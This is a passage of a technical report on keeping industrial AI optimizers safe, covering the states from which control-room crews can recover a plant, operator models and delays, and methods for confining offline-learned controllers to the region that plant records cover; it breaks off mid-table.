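A time budget tests one state at a time. To find every state from which a crew could recover, an engineer can repeat the reachability calculation with a model of the operator in place of the ideal controller. In the simplest model, the operator does nothing during a dead time and then has a limited set of moves. The model can also include operator mistakes.

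The calculation then has two stages. The first finds the set $K_{\text{op}}$, from which the operator's moves, made without delay, would keep the plant within its limits $X$ despite the disturbances. The second works backward from $K_{\text{op}}$ over the dead time $\tau$, while the valves stay where the optimizer left them:

$$R_\tau = \{(x,u) : \text{with } u \text{ held, } x(t) \in X \text{ for } 0 \le t \le \tau \text{ and } x(\tau) \in K_{\text{op}}, \text{ for every disturbance}\}$$

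The valve positions $u$ are part of the state here because they determine where the plant drifts before anyone acts. Each valve therefore adds a dimension to the state, so grid-based methods require much more computation.

### The reactor with a slow operator

This example uses the same failure as the time budget. The optimizer holds the reactor steady at a temperature $x_0$ until it fails and the disturbance jumps from zero to 0.5 K/min.

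1. Before the failure, the extra cooling exactly balanced the self-heating, so $c = 0.1x_0$.
2. After the failure, the cooling stays at that value, and the temperature changes at the rate $0.1x + 0.5 - 0.1x_0 = 0.1(x - x_0) + 0.5$.
3. Starting from $x = x_0$, the rise after $t$ minutes is therefore $5(e^{0.1t} - 1)$.
4. Full cooling can save the reactor only below 15 K, so an operator who acts after $\tau$ minutes needs

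$$x_0 < 15 - 5(e^{0.1\tau} - 1)$$

A five-minute delay lets the temperature rise by 3.2 K, which lowers the limit to 11.8 K. The next five minutes lower the limit by a larger amount, 5.3 K, because the reactor heats itself faster as it warms. After 13.9 minutes, the operator cannot recover the reactor from any starting state at or above neutral.

The limit also depends on what the operator is willing to do. An operator who fears overcooling the reactor might use only half the extra cooling, 1 K/min. Under the worst disturbance, this stops the temperature rise only below $(1 - 0.5)/0.1 = 5$ K. Subtracting the 3.2 K rise during a five-minute delay leaves a limit of 1.8 K. The table adds some hypothetical mistakes.

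| What the operator does | Highest recoverable starting temperature |
|---|---|
| Applies full cooling at once | 15 K |
| Applies full cooling after 5 minutes | 11.8 K |
| From minute 5, adds 0.5 K/min of cooling every 2 minutes | 11.0 K |
| At minute 5, makes a useless move; applies full cooling at minute 7 | 9.9 K |
| At minute 5, shuts off the extra cooling; applies full cooling at minute 7 | 8.1 K |
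| Applies full cooling after 10 minutes | 6.4 K |
| Applies half the cooling after 5 minutes | 1.8 K |
| Applies full cooling after 15 minutes | None |

Opening the valve in cautious steps reduces the temperature margin by less than 1 K, while refusing to open it more than halfway reduces the margin by 10 K. For this reactor, a written instruction to go to full cooling would help more than a faster operator response.

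These limits ensure only that the crew can stop the rise. If the crew must also bring the reactor back to 5 K within 20 minutes of acting, the five-minute limit falls from 11.8 to 10.4 K. The limits also assume that the reactor was steady at takeover. If the optimizer had been letting it warm, with only 0.3 K/min of extra cooling, the five-minute limit would be 8.3 K. An optimizer constrained only by temperature could therefore still leave the recoverable region by moving the valve.

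The calculation should use a slow crew's delay, since about half of all crews would miss a limit based on the median. If that delay leaves too small a region, something has to hold the plant until people are ready. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robots, similarly says that a robot needs a safe waiting behavior if the delay in handing over to a human exceeds the remaining safety margin. A fixed valve position may not be enough. With 1.5 K/min of extra cooling, a reactor that starts below 10 K stays there under the worst disturbance, but without a disturbance it would cool from 5 K to its lower limit in four minutes. A simple feedback loop, such as the backup controller described earlier, would prevent both overheating and overcooling if it kept working after the fault that stopped the optimizer.

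### When people and automation share control

Operators can also act while the automation is running, and they may help it or work against it. *Reachability analysis for continuous systems under shared control* (Matni and Oishi, 2009) defines three kinds of set for such systems. The last column of the table applies them to the reactor, with a working automatic controller and an operator who can add or remove 0.5 K/min of cooling with a hand valve.

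| Set | What it assumes of the user | Upper edge for the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | The user may make any possible move, even the worst | 10 K |
| User-invariant | The user stays within a restricted range of moves, or keeps hands off | 15 K (hands off) |
| User-assisted-invariant | The user makes a helpful move when one is needed | 20 K |

In their example, an object must keep its position and speed between −5 and 5. The automation can brake or accelerate it by up to 3 units, and so can the user. The object starts at position 4 with speed 3. If the user does nothing, it stops after $3^2/(2 \times 3) = 1.5$ units, which takes it past the limit of 5. If the user also brakes fully, it stops after 0.75 units and stays within the limit. If the user accelerates it by 2 units instead, it takes 4.5 units to stop. The starting state is therefore in the user-assisted-invariant set but not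 in the hands-off one.

The invariant set is often empty because the calculation assumes that the user works against the automation. When Matni and Oishi apply the method to an aircraft landing, they therefore let the pilot use only 25% of the normal input range against the automation. They consider this a reasonable estimate of normal flying, but the safety of the resulting set depends on pilots staying within that range.

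Their earlier paper, *Reachability-based abstraction for an aircraft landing under shared control* (2008), describes the accident behind this work. In 1994, the crew of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally started an automatic climb. They pushed the nose down to continue the landing, while the automation turned the horizontal stabilizer to raise the nose. When they gave up the landing and took manual control, the stabilizer was still in its full nose-up position. Their command to climb, which would have been normal with the stabilizer in its usual place, made the aircraft rise too steeply and stall. The valve positions left by an optimizer could mislead a plant crew in the same way.

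All three sets differ from the recoverable region because they assume that the automation keeps working. The user-assisted set also assumes that the user makes the right move immediately. After an optimizer fails, the automation may only hold the valves at their last positions, and the operator acts late. Between 15 and 20 K, the reactor is in the user-assisted set, but the five-minute operator in the earlier table has no chance of saving it.

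### Crews that take over too early

So far the operator has acted only after the optimizer fails, but operators can also switch off an optimizer that is working properly. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, model this with a second safe set, made up of the states the supervisor believes are safe. That belief rests on the supervisor's possibly wrong idea of how the machine moves. When the machine leaves this set, the supervisor intervenes, even if the machine could have recovered on its own.

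McPherson and colleagues had 12 people supervise simulated vehicles that had to steer around obstacles. Each participant first drove a vehicle for a minute, then watched vehicles approach an obstacle and chose when to step in. The researchers had computed a library of safe sets, each for a different maximum turning rate, and picked the one that best explained where that participant intervened. In the main task, the vehicles failed to detect an obstacle 20% of the time, and the participant had to remove the obstacle before a crash.

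Participants made an average of 12.54 needless interventions per trial when the vehicles turned away only at the edge of the true safe set, and 7.31 when the vehicles kept to the learned set, meaning the states the participant believed were safe (p = 0.0328). A generic set that doubled the apparent size of every obstacle reduced the average to 4.68, but this was not significantly different from the result with the learned set. The learned set did not significantly improve trust either.

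A plant could probably reduce early takeovers in the same way, by keeping the optimizer within states that operators consider safe. The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI were reacting to valve moves they had not expected. Engineers could search the plant historian for states in which crews switch the optimizer off, though the result for the generic set suggests that a plain back-off might work as well. Faults would also be easier to detect. If a healthy optimizer never leaves the region that the crew believes is safe, any departure signals a fault, and the crew doesn't have to wonder whether the software is about to correct itself.

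An early takeover is usually easier than a forced one, since the operator has chosen the moment and is already paying attention. Mistaking an unsafe state for a safe one is the more dangerous error. McPherson and colleagues assumed that supervisors err on the side of caution, and excluded participants whose learned sets were not cautious. Plant operators may not be so cautious about a reactor that the optimizer is holding steady at 18 K, 7 K below its trip. The set of states that the crew believes are safe should therefore only ever shrink the calculated region.

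### A three-second delay in the cockpit

In an aviation study, a short delay in the pilot's response invalidated a safety proof. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) examines a neural network that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. The network updates its advice every second during the last 40 seconds before the aircraft meet. The study divides the possible encounters into 3.65 million cells and calculates every state the aircraft could reach. If the pilot responds immediately and accelerates within assumed bounds, and the other aircraft flies level, the two can never come within 100 feet vertically as they pass.

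The calculation included a delay of up to three seconds by letting the pilot follow any advice from the previous three seconds and combining all the states that could result. With this delay, it no longer guaranteed that the aircraft would stay far enough apart. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is slightly below the other and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still climbing. Once the pilot's aircraft is above the other, the network advises a climb, just as the pilot starts to obey the earlier advice to descend. This cycle can repeat until the aircraft come too close.

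Julian and Kochenderfer restored the guarantee by preventing the system from reversing its advice more than once, without requiring the pilot to respond any faster. In a plant, software that recommends recovery moves could cause the same problem if it recalculated them every few seconds while the operator was still carrying out the last one. An engineer can check for this by including recent recommendations in the state, as Julian and Kochenderfer did.

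### Learning the operator's behavior from data

One can fit a model to records of what people did instead of assuming a delay and a list of moves. Choi, Byeon and Hwang, in *Data-driven Forward Stochastic Reachability Analysis for Human-in-the-Loop Systems* (2023), use a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, to describe how people's control inputs vary with the state of the machine. For any state, the mixture gives a probability distribution over the person's next input. The program draws samples from this distribution, simulates the machine one step ahead for each, fits a new mixture to the results and repeats.

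The model of the operator was fitted to 145 of 150 recorded landings of a simulated multi-rotor aircraft along two routes, and the other five were kept for validation. Two existing methods, using the same model, predicted a region that covered both routes. The new method put most of the probability on the route the person was flying, up to seven seconds ahead.

In *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets*, Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues (2017) take a related approach to drivers. They look for the most precise set of states that contains the observed trajectories up to a chosen probability, leaving out outliers.

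A tighter prediction helps a warning system avoid false alarms, but it is less useful for setting an optimizer's limits. The outliers may include an operator who closed the wrong valve, and the limits have to allow for that mistake. There would also be little data to learn from, because a plant with one takeover a month would need more than 12 years to record 150 of them. Few of those would start from an operating point the optimizer had just found.

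### Models of control-room crews

Measured reaction times are the easiest part of an operator model to obtain, but they can be misleading. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on drivers, defines takeover time as the interval from the takeover request to the driver's first conscious input. By that definition, a crew that quickly makes the wrong adjustment counts as having taken over. In 51 minutes, the crew at Martinez made several adjustments but never shut the heater down.

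*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to a plant takeover. In it, 47 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through equipment failures, some with AI suggestions and some without. Those with suggestions reacted to alarms and recovered from them faster, but the two groups recovered the plant nearly equally often, and their failures had nearly the same consequences. If the same is true of crews, an engineer who shortened the delay in the model because the crew had a new support tool could overestimate the recoverable region.

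Abbas and colleagues then fitted a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved condition from a series of observations. In the scenario with the most alarms, it predicted failure from process readings, alarms and the participants' actions with 95.8% accuracy, often well in advance. But the participants were students with limited knowledge of chemical engineering and control rooms, and Abbas and colleagues leave testing the predictions in use to future experiments. The model also predicts failure only once an upset is under way, whereas an engineer setting limits for an optimizer needs to know before the takeover which states the crew could handle.

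Other researchers have tried to model diagnosis itself. Balaji, Shahab and colleagues (2023), in *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators’ performance in process industries*, built a simulated control-room operator on ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory, attention and decision-making. According to Abbas and colleagues, the simulated operator found the cause of a disturbance and started the necessary control actions, and its performance generally agreed with that of 11 participants. Shahab and Iqbal, in *HMM-based models of control room operator's cognition during process abnormalities*, use hidden Markov models to represent what operators believe about cause and effect in the process. The second part, published under the same title (2022), tested this approach on 10 people doing 486 tasks and found that it could track their learning accurately. Neither approach has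 yet produced a map of recoverable states.

*Validation of Cognitive Models for Collaborative Hybrid Systems with Discrete Human Input* (Vinod, Tang and colleagues, 2016) combines a cognitive model, ACT-R, with a reachability calculation. The study used ACT-R to predict which of two commands people would choose for a swarm of simulated robots. In 39 of 50 starting arrangements, the predicted share of the area that the swarm would cover was within 0.01 of the average for eight participants. However, participants made only one choice per trial, at the start, and the method cannot handle outcomes that depend on safety, which are the ones that matter in a takeover.

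Nobody in this literature has validated an operator model that predicts the states from which a control-room crew can recover a plant. For a different purpose, nuclear researchers have compared predictions from human reliability methods with the performance of real crews in simulated scenarios, as described in an NRC report on the International HRA Empirical Study. In a similar study for optimizers, researchers would predict whether a crew would recover the plant from each of many starting states, and then have crews try.

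Without such a study, engineers can still account for misdiagnosis by calculating the limit for each plausible wrong diagnosis and keeping the lowest. For the reactor with a five-minute delay, assuming that operators mistakenly shut off the extra cooling for two minutes would lower the limit from 11.8 to 8.1 K. The calculation is easy, but the engineers have to judge which mistakes are plausible and how long a crew would persist in them.

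## How can an optimizer be confined to the region that plant records cover?

The calculations described so far require a model of the plant, and few plants have one that stays accurate far from normal operation. Most plants do have years of records in their historian. Engineers can fit a model to these records or train an optimizer on them directly, but the result is trustworthy only in the data support, the region of states and actions that the records cover densely. Engineers therefore have to decide where this region ends and constrain the optimizer to stay inside it.

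### Why an optimizer finds a model's mistakes

Suppose 100 settings would all earn the same profit, and a model predicts the profit from each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1%. The errors average zero, so the model looks unbiased in an ordinary accuracy test. But the optimizer chooses the setting with the highest prediction, which is on average about 2.5% too high. Errors are usually larger where records are sparse, so the chosen setting tends to come from there.

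In *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021) trained a neural network to predict a car engine's torque and emissions from its fuel injection, speed and compression ratio. They then used an optimizer to search for the engine and driving pattern with the lowest emissions on a 25-minute trip. The optimizer had to keep each input between its lowest and highest values in the training data, but it still chose a combination of inputs for which there were no data, and the network predicted impossible, negative emissions.

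Offline reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy from a fixed set of records without trying anything on the plant, has the same fault in its training. Many of its methods learn a Q-value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For each recorded step from $s$ to a next state $s'$ with reward $r$, training moves $Q(s,a)$ toward the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

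where $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The maximum covers every possible action in $s'$, including those that nobody has ever taken there. If the best recorded action is worth 100 but the function wrongly gives an untried one 130, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the target is 27 too high. The value of the step before that can then come out 24 too high, so a bad guess outside the records also corrupts the values inside them.

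Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, use the term "extrapolation error" for this overrating of actions that the data don't cover. Software that can experiment will try an overrated action, receive a poor reward and correct its estimate, but the error persists when the software has only fixed records to learn from. In one experiment with a simulated hopping robot, two agents learned from the same data with the same algorithm. The agent that had not chosen the actions in the data did much worse in every trial than the one that had. An agent trained on an expert's runs overrated actions that the expert would not have taken, soon drifted to them and failed to learn the task.

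One proposed remedy is to restrict the optimizer's policy to actions that resemble recorded ones and lead to states that are also in the records. Both conditions are necessary because a familiar valve move can still take the plant to a temperature that the records don't cover.

### Where do the records end?

If a plant's operators always open the cooling valve further when they raise the feed, the records form a diagonal band on a plot of feed against cooling. Separate bounds on the two variables permit the whole rectangle around that band, including the corner with full feed and minimum cooling, which nobody has tried. More variables make this worse. A circle fills 79% of the square around it, but in ten dimensions a ball fills only about 0.25% of the cube around it. If the records filled such a ball, almost all of the permitted box would contain no data. *Obey validity limits of data-driven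 models* (Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues, 2020) reports that most earlier studies nevertheless used separate bounds.

The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every record. With two variables, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. It excludes the empty corner, and an optimizer can handle it easily because it consists of linear inequalities. When Yang and colleagues used this boundary, their engine designs resembled the training data again. But if a plant makes two products at very different temperatures, the hull also includes everything in between, and one faulty reading can stretch it a long way. The hull also fails with many variables. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue from theory and experiments that in more than 100 dimensions, new points almost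 never fall inside the hull of existing data. A hull around the readings of several hundred sensors would therefore reject most normal operation.

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) can follow dents and holes. It allows a point $x$ if

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, e^{-\lVert x - x_i \rVert^2 / w^2} - \rho \;\ge\; 0$$

Each term is a bump of width $w$ centered on a record $x_i$, and the point is allowed if the weighted bumps add up to at least the threshold $\rho$. Training sets $\rho$ and the weights $\alpha_i$, which are zero for records well inside the boundary, so the formula stays short even when the historian holds many records. The engineer sets the maximum share of records that training may leave outside the boundary. A share of 3% excludes many faulty readings but may also exclude rare genuine events. If the bumps are too narrow, the boundary shrinks onto individual records,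 and if they are too wide, it encloses holes in the data. Schweidtmann and colleagues note that choosing the width automatically is difficult.

Three other tests measure how unfamiliar a point is:

- **Distance to the nearest records.** Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, average the distance to the ten nearest records. They count a point as outside the data if this average exceeds the 99th percentile of the same measure in runs kept out of the training. The result depends on how the engineer scales the variables, but it is easy to explain to operators, because the software can show them the recorded hours it considers closest.
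- **Disagreement between models.** Several models trained on the same records tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge elsewhere. They can also be wrong together, especially if they are of the same type.
- **Reconstruction error.** An autoencoder is a network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. If it rebuilds a point badly, the point is probably unfamiliar. The reverse does not hold, because as Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show, an autoencoder can perfectly rebuild points that lie far from the normal data.

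The weakness of autoencoders matters especially for an optimizer. In the feed-and-cooling example, an autoencoder that had learned only the ratio of feed to cooling could reconstruct without error a point with twice the highest recorded feed and twice the cooling. An optimizer whose objective rises with throughput would move in that direction.

Whichever test they choose, engineers should apply it to the whole path of a move, because a change of set point can begin and end in states that the records cover but pass through states that they don't. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) handles a similar problem for vehicle maneuvers by requiring the model to be valid at every point of the planned trajectory. It doesn't require validity elsewhere, since doing so would rule out good designs because of conditions that no maneuver reaches.

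### Choosing between a hull and a classifier

Schweidtmann and colleagues examine the shape of the data before choosing the boundary. Their method, persistent homology, in effect draws a small ball around every record and lets the balls grow. Neighboring balls merge, and rings of balls may form and then fill in. Groups that stay separate for a long time are real clusters, and rings that stay open as long surround real holes. If the method finds separate clusters or holes, they use the SVM, and otherwise they use the convex hull.

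They compared the two boundaries on eight invented data sets with two variables, training a neural network on each and then minimizing the network's prediction. The largest difference came from a banana-shaped set. The hull included the dent of the banana, and the optimizer chose a point there where the network predicted −5.2 although the true value was about 3.3. With the SVM, the error at the chosen point was 0.11. A few noisy points around a plain square also caused an error of 2.14 with the hull, compared with 0.07 with the SVM.

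A banana-shaped data set has no hole and forms a single cluster, however, so the procedure would have chosen the hull for the data set on which the hull did worst. Schweidtmann and colleagues acknowledge that persistent homology reveals only some of the cases in which a hull is inadequate. Since the SVM did not do noticeably worse on any of the eight sets, it seems the better default when there is time to compute it. The researchers also cut the SVM's solution times with their own solver from minutes to under a second, by writing the problem so that the solver varies only the model's inputs and not the intermediate quantities.

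The industrial example is a sulfur recovery unit at Priolo, Italy, which burns waste gases from a refinery. The unit works best when its exhaust contains twice as much hydrogen sulfide as sulfur dioxide, and the controller adjusts a secondary air flow to reach this ratio. Two neural networks predicted the concentrations from 20 inputs, which were five gas and air flows measured at the current time and at three earlier times. The roughly 10,000 samples in the plant records had several holes and a separate cluster, so the procedure selected the SVM.

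The solver found the best air flow in 0.33 seconds, and the networks predicted almost exactly the desired ratio. But this was a single control step from one recorded operating point, with the other 19 inputs fixed. Without a physical model of the unit, Schweidtmann and colleagues could not study how the controller would behave in continuous operation. The example shows that the problem can be solved fast enough for control with the boundary included, but it does not test whether the prediction was right.

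### HOFLON

A penalty for leaving the data is a common alternative to a strict boundary. *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (Schweidtmann, Bongartz and Mitsos, 2022) lists distance to the training data as one such penalty. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) instead uses reconstruction error, in a controller meant for start-ups and changes of product grade, which experienced operators have traditionally run by hand.

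HOFLON learns two models from records of past transitions. The first, called the critic, predicts the future reward of an action. Its training uses the rewards that actually followed in the records, so it avoids the maximum in the usual target. The second is an autoencoder that learns the manifold, the thin, possibly curved region in which the recorded states and actions lie. At every control step, the controller searches for the action $a$ that maximizes

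$$Q(s,a) - \lambda_1\,\phi(s,a) - \lambda_2\,\lVert a - a_{\text{previous}} \rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ is the reconstruction error and the last term discourages abrupt moves. The search reintroduces a maximum over all possible actions, this time while the plant is running, and the penalty $\lambda_1\phi$ has to keep it near the records.

In the first test, HOFLON started up a simulated polymerization reactor. It had to bring the polymer concentration to 100 kg/m³ and hold the temperature near 350 K by adjusting the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. The records came from 100 simulated start-ups under simple automatic controllers with randomly chosen settings, so they contained no human decisions. HOFLON earned an average reward of 13,044, compared with 10,135 for the recorded runs and 10,583 for implicit Q-learning, a leading offline method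 that never evaluates unrecorded actions during training. The best recorded run earned 12,327. Chan and colleagues explain that HOFLON can exceed this by combining actions from different runs.

The second test was a grade change on a simulated paper machine with four adjustable inputs. The paper's weight had to rise from 64 to 102 g/m² and its ash content from 7 to 17%. HOFLON again scored higher on average than implicit Q-learning and the best recorded run. It kept ash and moisture closer to target than the recorded controllers or implicit Q-learning did, but the weight was somewhat further off target.

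Chan and colleagues, from the same group at Imperial College London, later measured how much the penalty contributes. They repeated the reactor start-up with and without the penalty, using five separately trained critics and three sequences of measurement noise. They also replaced both models with a Gaussian process, which supplies a predicted reward $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$, and chose actions by $\mu - \kappa\sigma$, again with a small penalty for abrupt moves.

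| Critic and penalty | Failed runs | Median reward | Worst reward | Steps outside the data, first 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, no penalty | 4 of 15 | 13,020 | −2,782 | 45% |
| Decision trees, HOFLON's published penalty | 0 of 15 | 13,393 | 12,411 | 35% |
| Decision trees, penalty 10,000 times as large | 0 of 15 | 13,372 | 13,013 | 22% |
| Gaussian process, $\kappa = 0$ | 13 of 15 | −261,594 | −261,752 | 80% |
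| Gaussian process, $\kappa = 3$ | 0 of 15 | 13,464 | 13,398 | 7.5% |

The Gaussian process with $\kappa = 0$ shows how badly an unrestrained optimizer can fail. The coolant temperature had stayed between 340 and 344 K in all the records, but in the failed runs the controller raised it to the maximum of 400 K. That far from the data, the model predicted the average reward, which did not reflect the danger. The reactor went into thermal runaway and exceeded 550 K.

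HOFLON's published penalty was weak. In a typical start-up state, the critic's prediction varied by 247 over the possible actions, while the penalty varied by only 0.024. The penalty still helped because a decision-tree model predicts the same value for whole blocks of actions, so even a tiny penalty can determine which action in a block is chosen. Even so, about a third of the controller's early steps were outside the data. Decision trees are also risky to use outside the data. In *A Simulation-Driven Digital Workflow Integrating Bayesian Optimization for Early-Stage Process Design* (2026), tree-based models of a methyl acetate process became less accurate outside their training range.

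A stronger penalty kept the controller closer to the data and improved the worst run, but barely changed the median. The evidence is limited to one simulated reactor that always started from the same state, and only the measurement noise and the trained critic varied. Chan and colleagues also chose $\kappa = 3$ using the same noise sequences that produced their reported results.

### Correcting an action after the policy has chosen it

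In July 2025, a few months before HOFLON, the same group had tried to make offline policies safer by correcting their actions. In Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, a second network predicts the cost $c(s,a)$ of each action, meaning how far the polymer concentration and temperature will be from their targets. The software then shifts the policy's action a little in the direction that lowers this cost:

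$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\,\nabla_a c(s,a)$$

The step size $\eta$ is small. The network's structure makes the cost convex in the action, so the correction can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

The tests covered a start-up and two grade changes of the simulated reactor, scored on a scale where 0 is the worst recorded run and 100 the best. The correction raised the average score of a policy that only imitated the records from 39.5 to 71.3. It raised the average for implicit Q-learning only from 92.0 to 92.3, but it raised the score of that policy's worst start-up from 72.7 to 81.1.

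This correction could complement a data boundary but not replace one, because it moves an action toward a lower predicted cost, not toward the records. The cost network also learned from the same data as the policy, so its corrections may be wrong where the data are thin. In one of the grade changes, the convex network and an ordinary network trained on the same records often differed on whether to raise or lower the coolant temperature.

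### DeepThermal

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports using offline learning to improve combustion at four coal-fired power stations in China. Each system learned from one or two years of records. At a typical unit, engineers reduced the data from more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls to 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 actions. They left out very old records because the equipment had since changed.

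The records alone might not have contained the best strategy, so the team also fitted a simulator to them and let the policy practice on it. Two filters limited how far the policy could trust the simulator:

1. The software added small random changes to the simulator's inputs and discarded any simulated step whose prediction varied too much.
2. A second network estimated how densely the records covered each remaining step. If the density was below a threshold, the software reduced the reward for that step, and the reduction grew as the density fell.

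The first filter accepts some steps outside the records if the simulator seems reliable there, because a model can extrapolate well when the pattern is simple.

In six tests at two of the stations, most of them 60 to 90 minutes long, the peak gain in combustion efficiency ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a gain of half a point saves a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. The tests compared efficiency before and after, without a control period, so changes in the coal or the weather could account for part of the gain. The system displayed its recommendations, and operators carried them out by hand. Both filters acted only during training, so operators had to judge whether a recommendation was too unusual to follow.

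In some other industrial uses, engineers deliberately let the controller learn beyond the records. Bloor and colleagues describe a temperature controller for an industrial distillation column that was trained on historical data and then fine-tuned in operation. They also note that process engineers have paid little attention to methods for estimating a policy's performance from old records before it is deployed. Such methods would be valuable, but they can't reliably evaluate actions that the records don't contain.

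### Penalties and hard limits

With a penalty, the optimizer leaves the region the records cover whenever the predicted gain exceeds the increase in the penalty. Durkin and colleagues intend this, describing HOFLON as staying near the records unless the critic predicts a gain large enough to justify a controlled deviation. But a large predicted gain outside the records can also come from a large model error. A hard limit such as $f(x) \ge 0$ is therefore safer for confining an optimizer, because no predicted profit can override it.

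An optimizer cannot always satisfy a hard limit. The region that the records cover is not necessarily control invariant, so there may be no action that keeps the plant inside it, and a new feedstock or a failed pump can push the plant out whatever the optimizer does. When no permitted action exists, the optimizer should hand over to a backup controller that does not depend on the learned model. It should also keep some distance from the boundary so that this rarely happens.

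The boundary provides evidence that the model's predictions are valid where the optimizer uses them. In the earlier one-state reactor, the linear model underestimates self-heating by 1.1 K/min at 15 K, but by only 0.14 K/min at 6 K. If the records extend to 6 K and the optimizer stays below that, an allowance of 0.15 K/min covers the error. Extra cooling of more than 1.25 K/min then stops the temperature from rising past 6 K, even under the worst disturbance.

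This argument holds only if the records also show the effect of that much cooling at about 6 K. Operators may never have needed so much, because strong corrective moves are rare in a plant that runs well. A historian can therefore hold many records of a state but almost none of the action that would bring the plant back from it. Engineers should check separately that the records cover the recovery moves, and add data from planned tests or a physical model where they don't. Even then, good coverage supports only the model's predictions and doesn't show that the crew knows how to run the plant in that state.

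## Does a well-recorded operating region mean the crew knows how to run it?

Dense records of an operating region support a model's predictions there. They are much weaker evidence that today's operators could run the plant there by hand, because software may have been in control for most of the recorded hours. Before 2022, operators moved the valves of the butadiene column at Yokkaichi by hand, so most recorded hours were also hours of practice. Since the AI took over, the records have kept growing, but most of the practice has stopped. A model of the column should therefore be better in 2026 than it was in 2022, but the crew is probably worse at running it.

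### Four cases

| Do the records cover the state? | Could the crew handle it by hand? | Example | Consequence for the optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The Yokkaichi column before 2022 | It may operate there if the crew would have time to respond |
| Yes | Doubtful | The same column after four years under AI control | Its predictions are sound, but the crew needs practice or a backup controller |
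| Barely | Yes | An emergency shutdown that crews drill regularly | The crew can get the plant to safety, but predictions from the records are unreliable |
| No | No | The 400 K coolant that an unrestrained optimizer chose in a simulated reactor | It should stay out |

A boundary fitted to recorded data, such as one learned by a one-class support vector machine, excludes the reactor with the 400 K coolant but permits the Yokkaichi column in both periods. Redrawing the boundary every few months to include new records can make matters worse, because the optimizer's own operation then enlarges the region it may use, even though no operator has gained any experience there.

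A model can also be valid where there are no records, because a simulator based on physical laws can predict unrecorded situations (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2022, *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation*). Plants widely use such simulators to train operators for start-ups, shutdowns and abnormal conditions. The same simulator can therefore improve both the model and the crew, but operators learn from it only if they practice on it.

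### What the historian leaves out

A historian typically archives each control loop's mode along with its measurements and settings, according to *Sample-Efficient Counterfactual Tuning for Compressor Pressure Control* (2025). An engineer can tell from the mode whether the loop was in automatic or manual, but not who was on shift, what they understood about the plant, or why they moved a valve. Even when the control system lists a loop as manual, an optimizer rather than a person may have been writing the valve positions directly.

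Some of the missing information is recorded elsewhere. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) recommends using shift turnover logs and alarm data to identify abnormal periods. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports that plants also log manual interventions but rarely analyze them. At one gas production company, the way the data had been recorded made it hard to learn anything meaningful about operators' behavior.

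The historian also loses many of the moves themselves. Most historians use swinging-door compression, which AVEVA describes in the documentation for its PI historian. After storing a reading, the historian stores nothing more as long as a single straight line fits all the later readings within a set tolerance. The trend then shows straight lines between the stored points. Control Global describes plants that still sample every 10 seconds with a tolerance of 1%, out of habit. If an operator steadied a level by nudging a valve half a percent at a time, such an archive would show a flat line.

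Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, examined an archive of 21 signals from a chemical company and found that the historian's compression had kept as few as one reading in 94. As a rule of thumb, they consider data usable, with caution, if the historian has kept at least one reading in three. Only five of the 21 signals met that standard. They also warn that the reconstructed trend may show the wrong size for a brief event.

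Averaging hides operators' brief corrections. Suppose an operator stops a rising level by opening a valve 6 percentage points further for 40 seconds. This raises the valve's hourly average position by less than 0.1 percentage points. Readings taken once a minute, still the default at many plants, could miss the move.

Engineers then remove some of the best evidence of what a crew knows when they clean the data for modeling. *Data Historians* (McMillan, 2026) collects advice from automation specialists, including Mark Darby, who suggests that before fitting a model, engineers cut out periods with loops in the wrong mode, valves fully open or shut, or large upsets. This is sensible for the model, but operators were often running the plant by hand during those periods. To judge what a crew knows, an engineer has to use the data from before this cleaning.

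### Counting the hours that matter

A better measure of familiarity would count only the hours in which people moved the valves, and give more weight to recent hours and to operators who still work there:

$$F = \sum_h m_h \, p_h \, 2^{-a_h/H}$$

For each recorded hour $h$ in the region, $m_h$ is the share of the main valves that operators were moving by hand, $p_h$ is the share of those operators who still work in the control room, and $a_h$ is the hour's age. An hour loses half its weight every $H$ years.

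Suppose the historian holds 4,000 hours of data from one operating region of a column with two main valves. (All the figures are invented.) Software moved both valves in 3,520 of those hours. The table shows what remains of the other 480 if $H$ is one year.

| When | Hours with hand control | Share of valves moved by hand | Weight for age | Operators still there | Hours that count |
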